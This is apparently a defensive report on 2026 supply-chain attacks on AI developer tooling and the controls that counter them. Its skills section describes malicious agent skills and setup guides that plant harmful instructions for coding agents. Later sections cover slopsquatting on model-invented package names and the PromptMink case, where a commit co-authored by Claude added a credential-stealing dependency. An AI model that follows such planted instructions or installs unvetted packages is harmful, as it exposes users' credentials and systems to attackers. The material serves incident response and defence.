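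Audit results on skill marketplaces need careful reading. An audit record from skills.sh (2026) applies to one commit on one date. skills.sh's *react-modernization* (2026) carries a warning that the skill tells agents to run scripts from other websites, and the owners of those scripts can change them without touching the skill. ClawHub's *PRISM OS SDK* (2026) has a "Pass", although the audit found that its code could trade despite the promise of "No trading execution" in its documentation. ClawHub's scanner doesn't run the skills it examines. It rated ClawHub's *CLAWLOGIC Trader* (2026) suspicious, partly because the skill relied on an unpinned package, but the skill stayed listed.

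### The malicious Claude Code extension

Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026) gives the period as about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) cites Cursor's notice for two version numbers, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313. Early reports mentioned only 2.1.313, so a team that searched only for that version could have missed some affected machines.

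The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It added the attacker's login key to the machine, tried to open a remote connection, and installed scripts that would survive a restart. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), it also sent out details of the machine and the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like credentials.

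Cursor said that Anthropic had not developed the malicious version and that it had no evidence of a problem with other versions or the official distribution. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic confirmed to Microsoft that its systems were not compromised. Microsoft also knew of no malicious copies on its own marketplace or on npm.

Researchers disagree about whether the malicious Claude Code extension was distributed through Open VSX. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) states that its sample came from the official listing on Open VSX and that the attacker's method of access was unknown. The security firm Phorion also reported finding the malicious version on Open VSX. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputes this and says the attack occurred in Cursor's own marketplace. Cursor shut that marketplace down, replaced its access keys and rebuilt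 it, which is consistent with Sharma's account but doesn't prove it.

Either way, a user who checked the publisher's name would have seen Anthropic's, and Sharma said the check "doesn't help when the publisher is real". OpenSourceMalware found that only one file differed from the normal extension, so a comparison with Anthropic's own build would have exposed the change. A one-day hold on extension updates would have kept out both versions.

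### Skills that changed after listing

Paperclip is a popular AI tool that comes with its own skills. On July 2, 2026, an attacker created an organisation on GitHub with a similar name and copied Paperclip's entire repository into it. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs what happened next:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 5 | skills.sh shows the first installs of the copied skills, which are still identical to the originals |
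| July 6 | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the repository |
| July 11 | The attacker adds a malicious setup guide in seven places, and the skills reach number 8 on the daily trending list |
| August 1 | Zenity notices the skills, which are still trending |
| August 2 | Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub remove them within 12 hours of Zenity's report |

A reviewer who approved the skills on July 5 would have judged their contents correctly. After July 11, the main files still described legitimate tasks, but the setup guide contained harmful instructions. An agent opened the guide only when it needed to install Paperclip. Some skills also sent agents to another skill that used the guide, so a reviewer had to follow those links to find it.

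The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI that July. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but the skills stayed malicious for about 22 days. Scanners routinely check new PyPI releases, whereas the skills changed through an ordinary commit that probably got no such check. A seven-day cooldown would have expired two weeks before anyone warned about the skills.

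The second PyPI package also had a clean public repository as a decoy. The repository's workflow downloaded files that the attacker had uploaded by hand, then released them through trusted publishing. Anyone who approved the package after reading the repository's source would have approved code they had not seen.

Attackers have used the same approach on extensions, sometimes much faster. The Hacker News' *Malicious VSX Extension "SleepyDuck" Uses Ethereum to Keep Its Command Server Alive* (2025) describes an extension that was harmless when it appeared on October 31, 2025, and became malicious with an update the next day.

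### Why installs are not victims

Like LiteLLM's download counts, an install counter can include automated downloads. It can also include repeat installs, copies that never ran and installs from before the malicious update. These figures measure different things:

| Case | Published figure | What is known about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code extension, October 2026 | Up to 5,000 users | The attacker could not have logged in to most Mac and Windows machines |
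| Copied Paperclip skills, July 2026 | More than 1.7 million installs | Number of victims unknown |
| SleepyDuck, November 2025 | 14,000 downloads before the malicious update | Number of victims unknown |
| Fake Solidity extension, 2025 | 54,000 downloads | One developer lost $500,000 |

Cursor's figure is an upper limit on users affected. On most machines, the malicious code lacked the administrator rights to turn on remote login. It could still send out information and leave its scripts behind, so those users were exposed even if nobody logged in remotely.

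The Paperclip total adds up the install counts of several skills that shared a repository and referred to one another, so one person could account for several installs. Zenity does not know how many separate users were affected. The researcher who found SleepyDuck thought its count was probably inflated to raise its search ranking. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* reports one loss in the Solidity case, which is only the loss that became public.

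Counts of malicious skills can mislead too. Paubox reports that the number found by one group of researchers rose from around 600 to more than 3,000 between March and May 2026. Over the same period, the number of skills scanned grew from 60,000 to nearly 900,000. The malicious share therefore fell from about 1% to about 0.3%, although the later skills may have come from different places. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity also found dozens of other dangerous skills and hundreds of reserved but empty package names.

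### Package names that models invent

Coding agents can also recommend packages that don't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker registers one of these invented names, and anyone who then follows the recommendation installs the attacker's package.

Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement, covering 16 models from 2023 and 2024. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open-source models 21.7%. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. These invented 3.6% to 5.0%, and the one open-weight model was no longer much worse than the rest. All five invented packages more often in Python than in JavaScript, which matters for the example company's gateway.

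Earlier versions of Churilov's paper overstated how often models invent package names, because they used old package lists and counted some correct import statements as errors. The November version checked every name against the live registries, which lowered each model's rate by about a fifth. It found 104 names that all five models had invented, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several AI companies' models.

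Of the 2,282 package names that the models invented, 25 appeared on a registry within about six months, at least one of them with malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware in the past. The test didn't cover agents that look up packages before recommending them, and newer models may invent fewer names. For a company, how often models invent names matters less than whether anything stops a package with an invented name from being installed.

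Asking a model to verify a name is a poor safeguard. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found that models recommended invented skills as well, and that a model asked to verify names was right only 51% of the time. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) found that models usually gave the wrong owner for the source repository of a newly popular project. A registry lookup catches unregistered names, but it can't distinguish a genuine package from one an attacker recently registered.

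Invented names can also spread without an attacker. In January 2026 the security researcher Charlie Eriksen registered react-codeshift, an npm name that already appeared in install instructions for agents in 237 GitHub repositories. Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that downloads of the empty package began at once. Aikido, Eriksen's employer, traces the name to a single commit of 47 model-written skills. People then copied and translated the skills without checking whether the package existed.

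Real packages chosen by agents also need checking. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) compared dependency changes by agents and by people. Agents chose a version with a known vulnerability 2.5% of the time, against 1.6% for people. The difference is small, but the agents' vulnerable choices were harder to fix. Of these, 36.8% required a major upgrade, which can break existing code, compared with 12.9% for people.

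### PromptMink and the missing record of review

Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, describes a real case from a campaign that the security firm ReversingLabs calls PromptMink. On February 28, 2026, a commit to openpaw-graveyard, an autonomous cryptocurrency trading agent, added the package @solana-launchpad/sdk. The commit listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author.

That package contained no malicious code of its own. One of its dependencies, @validate-sdk/v2, posed as a data validation tool and stole credentials, which could give the attackers access to users' wallets. A reviewer who read only the package named in the commit would have found nothing wrong. ReversingLabs had been detecting malicious versions of the dependency since October 2025, so a malware check of the full dependency list might have caught it.

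Pezo does not report whether anyone reviewed the commit before it entered the project. The co-author label implies that someone else, presumably a person, also worked on the commit, but it doesn't show who chose the package or who approved it. The article's title therefore attributes more of the responsibility to Claude than the published evidence supports.

Pezo argues that the attackers wrote their documentation to appeal to coding agents. The evidence is suggestive but thin, consisting mainly of the packages' elaborate descriptions, this commit, and a post by another agent that had used the same package. The documentation could have fooled a hurried programmer too.

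The two-layer design also helped the attackers recover from takedowns. When npm removed an earlier malicious dependency in October 2025, the attackers published a replacement the same day and pointed the clean-looking package to it. A package that passed review could therefore acquire a new malicious dependency in its next release.

### An admission procedure

For the example company, the following rules cover both the tools that programmers install and the packages that agents choose:

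1. **Keep an allowed list.** Each entry gives the marketplace, the publisher's account and the exact name. The company blocks everything else through its editor and network settings, because an agent may ignore a written instruction or follow a malicious skill instead.
2. **Fix the version.** The company turns off automatic updates for extensions. It copies each approved skill into its own repository, including every file the skill refers to, and does not admit a skill that fetches instructions from elsewhere while running.
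3. **Grant the fewest permissions that work.** An agent that edits one project needs that project's files, but not the programmer's cloud credentials or an owner's GitHub token like the one on LiteLLM's agent platform.
4. **Review again when code or permissions change.** The reviewer compares all the files with the approved version and asks why the tool needs any new access.
5. **Let agents propose new dependencies but not install them.** The agent opens a pull request with the package's exact name, the reason for it and the full change to the lock file. A person checks that the real project links to that package, how old it is, and what else it brings in.

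Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, recommends similar controls and a faster route for urgent security patches. The person who approves urgent updates to the gateway can also approve these patches, after checking each one against the publisher's announcement.

The rules would have worked unevenly on the cases above:

| Case | Rule most likely to help | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code extension | Fixed version | Someone installs the extension for the first time that day |
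| Copied Paperclip skills | Allowed list with the publisher's account | The reviewer mistakes the lookalike account for the real one |
| Invented package name | Agents may only propose | The reviewer assumes that a registered name is genuine |
| PromptMink | Review of the full lock file change | The reviewer checks only the package that the agent named |

### What the procedure costs in speed

Companies use coding agents largely because the agents work quickly and without supervision, so stopping them for every package would remove much of the benefit. However, new dependencies may be rare enough to make review practical. Suppose the example company's agents open 300 pull requests a month. At the 1.3% rate that Twist and Zhang measured, about four would add a new dependency. Reviewing each for half an hour would take about two hours a month.

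The work grows quickly if people also have to approve every version change. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* counted 53,277 dependency changes, including updates and removals, across 33,596 pull requests by agents. At that rate, the company would face about 476 changes a month. A person who has to approve hundreds of routine changes will probably stop reading them carefully.

A better division is to let automated tests and the cooldown handle routine updates to approved packages, and to require a person to review the change whenever the lock file gains a package name that nobody has approved. The rule has to cover transitive packages because the PromptMink attackers changed the dependencies of their clean-looking package. This means more than four reviews a month, because one update can add several new names, but still far fewer than 476.

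Waiting for approval is a larger problem for an agent that works overnight, because it may have to stop until a reviewer arrives. The company can reduce the delay by letting the agent try an unapproved package in a temporary container that holds no credentials and can reach only the internal mirror. The reviewer gets a working proposal in the morning, and the package enters the shared code only after approval. This exception suits experiments but not jobs that build or publish the product.

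A small feature may not need a package. An agent can often write a short data validation function faster than a person can review a new dependency. The company then has to test and maintain that code itself, so a well-maintained library is usually safer for cryptography or complex file formats.

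## Withdrawing a bad release and replacing credentials

The example company may at some point install or publish a malicious package. Removing the package from the registry is usually the quickest part of the repair. Replacing every credential the malicious code could have read can take days or weeks, and attackers have come back during that time.

### Why removal does not end the incident

On November 17, 2026, someone uploaded a malicious version, 1.26.1, of agent-framework, Microsoft's Python toolkit for building AI agents. PyPI quarantined it after 31 minutes, but the attacker could still publish. Two minutes later, the attacker uploaded 1.26.2, which lasted about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*.

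The new version hid its code under different file names. In *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, Read (2026) warns that searching for the names used in 1.26.1 would miss it.

Microsoft published its own account eight days later. In *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, Taylor (2026) points out that removing a package from PyPI does not delete copies already downloaded. Users have to check lock files, build logs, container images, internal mirrors and pip's caches for them.

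Credentials stolen by a malicious package also keep working after the package is withdrawn. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, withdrew the scanner's malicious release within hours on March 19, 2026, but five days later attackers used a token stolen through that release to publish the malicious LiteLLM versions. Similarly, StepSecurity found that an attack in early June used the same contributor's account as the May attack on durabletask, another Microsoft package.

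### The order of work

A publisher that discovers a malicious release under its own name should work in this order:

1. Stop publication. Disable the release workflows and delete the project's trusted publishers at the registry, which needs no change to any token on an infected machine.
2. Quarantine the version on every channel, including container tags, editor marketplaces and the company's own mirror, and post a short warning with the version number.
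3. Disconnect every machine that ran the malicious code from the network, but leave it switched on.
4. Copy the build, repository, registry and cloud logs to a place that the compromised accounts can't reach.
5. Revoke all the credentials that the code or the attacker could have read, in one operation.
6. Rebuild the pipeline and the affected machines from clean images, then create the new credentials there.
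7. Tell users which files are safe, by hash, and when the exposure began and ended.

Different people can do the first four steps at the same time. If the attacker is publishing with a stored token, the company has to revoke that token to stop publication, so it should isolate the machines that hold the token within minutes and revoke it immediately afterwards.

On PyPI, a publisher can also "yank" a version, which makes installers skip it by default. Yanking is too weak for malware, because installers still download a yanked version if it is pinned exactly, as it will be in a lock file made during the attack.

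A user who installed the release has a shorter list:

1. Find the affected machines from build logs and lock files, and disconnect them.
2. Save the evidence, including the installed package and the times at which it ran.
3. Revoke every credential those machines could reach, working from a clean computer.
4. Delete the affected environments, images and cached copies, and rebuild from a clean base.
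5. Check cloud, repository and registry logs for anything the attacker did with the credentials.

The last step includes looking for releases that nobody on the team made. A user who also maintains packages may have unknowingly published the malware, as many victims of the TanStack worm did.

A hosted runner is a temporary build machine that usually disappears when its job ends, so there is nothing left to disconnect and the logs may be the only evidence. The company should save them at once because an attacker may delete them. LiteLLM's attacker deleted the records of the release runs within minutes of publishing.

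Installing the previous version over the malicious one is unsafe. The malicious code in agent-framework ran whenever Python started, and pip is a Python program. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* reports a finding by the security firm JFrog that uninstalling the package with pip would run the code again. Microsoft tells users to rebuild from a clean image instead of downgrading in place.

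Investigators can also infect their own machines. In the August attack on keyv, the attacker added settings to the source repository that ran malicious code when someone opened the folder in an editor or a coding agent. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) notes that this could affect an engineer who had cloned the repository to investigate. A search for machines that installed the package would miss machines on which someone had only opened the source. The company should examine suspect repositories in a container with no credentials and no network.

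### Why Trivy's credentials had to go together

In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfigured GitHub workflow in the Trivy project and stole a privileged token. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but on March 19 attackers still had enough access to publish a malicious version of the Trivy scanner.

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* quotes Aqua's explanation that the credential replacement "was not atomic", meaning that Aqua did not revoke all the credentials at once. The replacement took a few days, during which an attacker with one valid token could have read the new secrets.

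Suppose an attacker has stolen two of the example company's credentials, a PyPI token and a GitHub token that can change workflows. On Monday the company replaces the PyPI token and stores the new one in its pipeline. The attacker then uses the stolen GitHub token, which still works, to add a workflow that reads the new PyPI token. On Wednesday the company replaces the GitHub token, but the attacker can still publish with the new PyPI token.

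Aqua says only that this could have happened. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes the fault a little differently, saying that the replacement was incomplete and left the attacker with working credentials. If somebody missed a credential, as LiteLLM did with its master key, revoking the rest at the same moment would not have been enough. The company needs a complete list of credentials before it starts, and afterwards it needs to check that each old one no longer works.

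The safest method is to revoke every old credential before creating any new ones. Builds and releases then stop until the new credentials are ready, which is probably why teams prefer to replace credentials one at a time. A company that can't stop all builds and releases should start with credentials that can be used to read or create others, such as an organisation owner's token or the login to its secret store. It should not store any new secret where someone could still read it with an old credential.

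The attack on Aqua continued after March 19. On March 22, the attacker published two more malicious Trivy images on Docker Hub and made internal Aqua repositories public. On March 24, Aqua still listed revoking and replacing credentials as ongoing work.

### Identity tokens that survive a password change

A build job on Azure can request a short-lived identity token, much as a GitHub job does for trusted publishing. The service that receives the token does not check a password, so changing passwords does not invalidate a token an attacker already holds.

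The code in agent-framework requested tokens for twelve Azure resources, and version 1.26.2 also requested identity tokens from GitHub workflows. If a company has configured Azure to trust one of those workflows, an attacker can exchange the workflow's token for access to Azure. In Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework*, StepSecurity warns that replacing stored secrets won't cancel tokens that a service has already issued.

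After an attack of this kind, the example company has three extra jobs:

- Remove the cloud permissions of any identity that the malicious code could have used, and restore them only after the old tokens have expired.
- Delete any trust between the cloud account and a workflow that nobody recognises or needs.
- Search the cloud logs for sign-ins by those identities from unfamiliar places.

Waiting for the tokens to expire isn't enough if the infected machine is still running with its permissions, because the malicious code can request new tokens. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that a build system able to do this "is itself a credential". Paulsen recommends deleting build environments after each job and blocking outgoing connections to unapproved addresses.

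It is unclear how many tokens the attacker obtained. StepSecurity could confirm only that the code tried to request them. According to KBY Technologies, JFrog found that the request to Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build service, was malformed and would have failed, although the job's ordinary access token could still have leaked.

TechRadar estimated from the package's usual traffic that the two versions were downloaded about 150 times. Read gives firmer evidence, reporting that the attacker collected the stolen data through a free web service that captured at most 50 requests. The attacker therefore received data from at most 50 machines, and possibly fewer, because one machine could have sent several requests. Each of those requests could still contain working cloud credentials.

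### Malware that reacts to revocation

In some attacks, revoking a stolen token can destroy the victim's files. Akamai, a cloud and security company, reports that the malware in the May 2026 TanStack wave left a background program running that used the stolen token. If someone revoked the token, the program immediately wiped the user's home directory.

The keyv malware checked its stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds. If GitHub rejected the token, the malware ran instructions that the attacker had supplied and could change remotely. Marinho says public analysis could not establish what those instructions did, so they might have deleted files, reinfected the machine or done nothing. The evidence is even weaker for a malicious release of pantheon-agents, a Python package for AI agents. Corgea's *Malicious code in pantheon-agents (PyPI)* says that the release's code "seems to threaten" to wipe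 data if it finds invalid GitHub tokens.

In the keyv case, disconnecting the machine prevents the reaction, because the malware acts only when it receives a rejection from GitHub. Disconnecting also stops the machine from sending out more data. Marinho advises against switching the machine off, because that would erase evidence in memory. The watching program deletes itself after about 24 hours, so someone should copy its files soon.

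Marinho would then remove the malware before revoking any credentials, and would revoke the npm token first because the worm uses it to spread. If the company intends to erase a machine, I would revoke its credentials once the machine is offline and someone has copied the evidence, without waiting for the malware to be removed. Malware on an offline machine can't detect that a token has stopped working, while the attacker can use the token from anywhere until the company revokes it. The machine must then stay offline until someone has rebuilt it.

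The decision is harder when nobody can reach an infected laptop, perhaps because its owner is travelling. If the stolen token can publish the gateway, the company should revoke it even at the risk of losing the laptop's files, because a malicious release could reach every customer. Recent backups make that risk much easier to accept.

Removing the package does not necessarily remove these programs. Akamai found that the malware in the TanStack wave also added itself to the settings of Claude Code and VS Code, where it survived an npm uninstall.

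### Replacing a code-signing certificate

A publisher can replace an upload token without its users noticing. Revoking a code-signing certificate is more disruptive because it affects genuine apps that people already have. OpenAI had to revoke certificates twice in spring 2026, after the Axios attack reached its signing job and the TanStack worm reached repositories that held its certificates.

| | After Axios | After TanStack |
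|---|---|---|
| Attack | March 31 | May 11 |
| Public notice | April 10 | May 13 |
| Date set for revocation | May 8 | June 12 |
| From notice to revocation | 28 days | 30 days |
| From attack to revocation | 38 days | 32 days |

After revocation, macOS would block new downloads and first launches of apps signed with the old certificate. Older versions would also lose updates and support, and might stop working. OpenAI waited about a month each time so that people could install a newly signed version through the apps' own updaters.

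While the revocation was pending, OpenAI arranged for Apple to refuse new notarizations that used the old certificate. An attacker who had stolen the certificate could still have signed a fake ChatGPT app, but macOS would have blocked the app for lacking notarization unless the user overrode the warning. OpenAI also reviewed everything notarized under the old certificates, found nothing unexpected, and said it would bring the revocation forward if it saw any misuse.

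The delay in April seems reasonable, since OpenAI had concluded that the malware probably hadn't taken the certificate. The delay in May is harder to judge, because OpenAI had confirmed by then that the worm took some credentials from the affected repositories but did not say whether the certificates were among them. A shorter deadline might have been justified, although it would have stopped some people's apps from opening. OpenAI did not give the date when the block on notarization began in either case, so outsiders can't tell how long a fake app might have passed Apple's check.

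OpenAI's April notice lists the earliest app versions signed with the new certificate, which were safe to keep. Its May notice lists the last versions signed with the old certificate, so users needed newer ones. An administrator who read the May list like the April one would have kept apps that were about to stop working.

The example company can't copy this arrangement for its container images, because no equivalent of Apple checks them. If it signs them with a stored key and somebody steals that key, it should sign its good images again with a new key and tell customers the same day to reject the old key. If it signs through Sigstore, there is no lasting key to revoke and a malicious image's signature will remain valid, so customers have to block the image by its hash.

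### Telling users what is safe

After an attack, a version number alone can mislead users about which code they are getting. In March, an attacker moved dozens of existing version tags of Trivy's GitHub action to malicious code and copied the original authors, dates and messages onto the new commits. GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags, and Aqua thinks the attacker may have deliberately locked them after changing them.

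The Trivy project had turned on GitHub's immutable releases on March 4, after the first theft. According to the project's security advisory, which GCVE reproduces, this protected version 0.35.0 of the action, which was published later. Older tags could still be moved. Users who had pinned the action to a safe commit hash were unaffected, and Aqua Security included the full hash of a safe commit in its instructions. Microsoft named agent-framework 1.26.0 as the last good version but gave no hash for it, so a user with an untrusted mirror would have to find the correct hash elsewhere.

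Deleting a malicious version also leaves it on machines that already have it. A program running 1.26.2 won't normally replace it with 1.26.0, because 1.26.0 is a lower version number. Once a publisher has secured its credentials, it can release the last good code again under a higher number, as Ethersphere did in November. This moves users off the malicious version, but they still have to treat the affected machines as compromised.

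### A timeline for Trivy 0.69.4

Three intervals show how well a publisher handled an attack: how long it took to notice the attack, to withdraw the release, and to replace every exposed credential. The table gives these intervals for Trivy 0.69.4, calculated from times reported by Aqua, except those for Docker Hub's images, which come from Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since release |
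|---|---|---|
| March 19, 18:22 | The malicious program becomes available | 0 |
| March 19, 20:38 | The Trivy team identifies the attack | 2 hours 16 minutes |
| March 19, 21:42 | The exposure period for the program ends | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| March 20, 05:40 | The exposure period for the GitHub action ends | 11 hours 18 minutes |
| March 22, about 16:00 | The attacker publishes two more malicious images | 2 days 22 hours |
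| March 23, about 08:00 | Docker and Aqua remove the malicious images | 3 days 14 hours |
| March 24, 05:43 | Aqua is still replacing credentials | 4 days 11 hours |
| No date published | Aqua finishes replacing credentials | Unknown |

Aqua describes the attack as contained at 20:38 on March 19, but by its own figures the malicious action stayed available for another nine hours. Docker warns about images downloaded between March 19 and the early hours of March 23. It doesn't date each version separately, so version 0.69.4 may have been removed from Docker Hub before the others. If a publisher reported only the channel where removal was fastest, it would give an exposure time of 3 hours 20 minutes.

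The last row is the most important one for users, and reports on other attacks often leave it out too:

| Case | Time to detection | Time to withdrawal | Credentials replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy, March 2026 | 2 hours 16 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes for the program | No completion date |
| agent-framework, November 2026 | No time from Microsoft | 31 minutes, then about 8 | No date |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 27 minutes, by an outsider | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI | Stolen tokens the same day, signing key in November |
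| OpenAI after Axios | No time given | No malicious release | Old certificate due for revocation after 38 days |
| OpenAI after TanStack | No time given | No malicious release | Old certificate due for revocation after 32 days |

Withdrawal times are the easiest to find, probably because registries record them and outside researchers watch for them. Only the publisher knows when it noticed the attack and when it finished replacing its credentials. Taylor does not explain how the attacker got permission to publish agent-framework either. Wiz's researchers think the attacker may have uploaded version 1.26.1 directly, because the repository had no matching release and the upload lacked the source archive that normally comes with a release.

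Unless a publisher says when it finished replacing exposed credentials, users can't tell whether it made its next release while the attacker still had access. Microsoft cautiously kept the agent-framework repository offline, without a return date, and asked users to stay on 1.26.0 until further guidance. When a publisher gives no such instruction, the example company should keep the last version whose hash it recorded before the attack and ask the publisher when the last exposed credential stopped working.

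## Auditing the release path against standards and law

To confirm that an old credential has been revoked, an auditor needs a log showing when each service rejected it, rather than the publisher's assurance. LiteLLM had an approval rule in October 2026 and still published malware, so a written rule is weak evidence that a control works.

### Testing each control

The example company can run all of these tests on its own systems with harmless files.

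| Control | Claim to test | Record that would prove it | Practical test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated credentials | Only the publishing job can read a publishing credential | A list of every credential and the jobs that can read it | Request the credential from a test job | The job receives it, or can request an identity token |
| Build isolation | One build can't affect another | An assessment of the build platform | Leave a marker file in the cache during an outsider's build, then run a release build | The release build finds the marker |
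| Release approval | Nobody can publish alone | A log naming two people and the file hashes | One person tries to start and approve a release | The release goes out |
| Signature checks | Machines refuse files from the wrong source | A written policy and a log of refusals | Try to install an unsigned file | The file installs, even with a warning |
| Pinning | One configuration always installs the same code | A lock file with hashes | Install on clean machines on different days and compare the files | The files differ |
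| Cooldown | No machine installs a release less than seven days old | The setting on each machine | Try to install a package released that day, inside and outside a project | The package installs |
| Agent admission | Agents can't install unapproved packages | The allowed list and its approvals | Ask an agent to use an unapproved package | The agent installs it |
| Revocation | Old credentials no longer work | A dated refusal for each one | Try each old credential | Any of them works |

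Before the credential test, an engineer should replace the real publishing token with a dummy, because build logs can expose what a job reads. The test job should report only whether it received a value. The engineer should repeat the test in the unit-test job, the security scan and a pull request from an outsider, since each may have different access. LiteLLM's pipeline would have failed this test before March 2026 because its security scanner could read the PyPI token.

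The approval test needs a copy of the release pipeline that publishes a dummy package to a private registry. One engineer, working alone, then tries to:

- approve a release they started
- skip the approval as an administrator
- publish from a side branch with a different workflow
- add a second account of their own to the list of approvers, and approve from that

Every attempt should fail or trigger a hold. The last attempt is the one LiteLLM most needed to make, given what its owner's stolen token could reach. The auditor should also check that the copy's settings match those of the real pipeline.

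For the signature test, the company removes the signature from one file, signs a second with the wrong identity and alters a third after signing. When testing a model, it also adds an unlisted script to the model's folder. A warning alone counts as a failure because an automated job will continue past it.

A configuration file can make software look more fully pinned than it is. Help Net Security's *Week in review* describes an MCP server configured to run one fixed release. James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found that it had run with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, although nobody had changed the configuration. An auditor would have found these changes only by comparing the installed files.

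The auditor can test build isolation against SLSA's level 3 requirements. Besides the rules on caches and signing secrets, these forbid a build from leaving behind anything that influences the next build's environment. According to SLSA, the TanStack attack violated all of these requirements.

A pass shows only that the pipeline met the requirements on the day of the test. LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule in the same week that the attacker published, so a test from the previous month would have missed the change. The company should repeat the credential and approval tests whenever the pipeline or the people who control it change.

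### The main incidents against the controls

In this table, "separated credentials" means no job with a publishing or signing credential runs other code. "Approval" means a second person approves the exact files, using an account and settings that the first person's account can't control. "Fixed version" means the user had locked a safe version by hash before the attack. The cooldown is seven days.

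An asterisk marks an inference. Entries without one follow from a published cause or timeline. "Unclear" means that too little is public to judge.

| Incident | Separated credentials | Provenance check | Approval | Fixed version | Cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Missed* | Missed | Blocked* | Blocked | Unclear |
| Trivy, March 2026 | Blocked* | Unclear | Unclear | Blocked | Limited* |
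| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Blocked | Missed* | Missed | Blocked | Blocked |
| OpenAI's signing job, March 2026 | Blocked | Blocked* | Missed | Blocked* | Blocked |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Limited | Missed | Limited* | Blocked | Blocked |
| Copied Paperclip skills, July 2026 | Missed | Limited* | Missed | Limited | Missed |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Missed | Limited | Blocked* | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code extension, October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Blocked | Blocked |
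| agent-framework, November 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Blocked | Blocked |

Nobody has published a root cause for the last two incidents, so their entries for fixed versions and cooldowns are based only on how long the malicious versions were available.

The Trivy attacker copied old dates onto new commits, so a cooldown that reads commit dates would probably have let the altered GitHub action through, but it would still have held back the new version of the scanner. Release approval would not have prevented the harm in OpenAI's case, which was the exposure of a signing certificate. The provenance entry for LiteLLM in October refers to the container image.

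Fixed versions and cooldowns look strongest, partly because the comparison favours them. A lock file blocks every new release, good or bad, and protects only the people who use it, while a publisher's control protects every user. Most of these attacks, though not the Paperclip skills, were also discovered within hours, which makes cooldowns look more effective.

The evidence for release approval is weaker. Both of its "Blocked" entries are inferences, and it would not have stopped three attacks because the attacker bypassed the publisher's release process or didn't need a release. It should still rank near the top for any publisher with a large audience. In October, the LiteLLM attacker controlled the pipeline, and no other control in the table would have protected users who install the newest version.

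### Where to start

Revoking any credential known to have leaked is the first priority for everyone, since LiteLLM and xAI both left a leaked credential working after someone had noticed the leak. The order of the remaining work depends on what an attacker could gain.

| Step | Small open-source project | Company that installs AI software | AI developer that ships signed applications |
|---|---|---|---|
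| 1 | Delete stored publishing tokens and publish from a separate job | Lock versions by hash and set a seven-day cooldown | Move signing keys to a job that downloads nothing |
| 2 | Remove unsafe triggers and shared caches from the release workflow | Allow only approved extensions, skills and MCP servers, at fixed versions | Require approval that no release engineer's account can override |
| 3 | Pin actions and build tools by hash | List all components, including transitive ones | Lock dependencies and set a cooldown on every build and developer machine |
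| 4 | Add a second approver, or a waiting period with an alert | Remove publishing and cloud credentials from ordinary laptops | Build twice on separate services, or move to SLSA Build level 3 |
| 5 | Publish provenance | Check provenance for the most important dependencies | Rehearse replacing the certificate and notifying users |

The small project separates its credentials first because doing so would have blocked or limited four of the nine attacks, and two maintainers can do it in an afternoon. It adds provenance last because provenance helps only users who check it.

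A company that installs AI software can't fix weaknesses at its suppliers, so it starts with the two controls that worked most often. It adds approved lists next because of the Paperclip skills. It should apply the new settings first to machines that hold valuable credentials.

A developer of signed applications has more to lose from a stolen key, so it should also keep its keys out of source repositories, where the TanStack worm could have reached OpenAI's certificates. Cooldowns come third only because the first two steps protect the developer's customers as well as its staff.

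### A gate that checks claims about models

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes automating several of these checks. Its "promotion gate" examines a model, adapter, dataset, package or container before it enters a company's trusted environment, such as one for training or deployment.

The gate relies on two sets of claims. Training claims describe how the publisher made the artifact: its data, code, dependencies, settings, hardware and training logs. Release claims describe how to use it safely, giving its identity and hash, file format, any embedded code, scan and test results, and required permissions. The publisher signs the training claims through Sigstore and ties them to the artifact's hash, so nobody can attach them to a different file.

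The gate then works in this order:

1. It checks the file format and refuses unsafe loading.
2. It verifies signatures and provenance, if there are any.
3. It scans packages and model files for malicious code.
4. For a high-risk artifact, it can also use warnings from monitoring tools that the company already runs, such as an unexpected network connection.
5. It allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact, and writes a record of the reasons.

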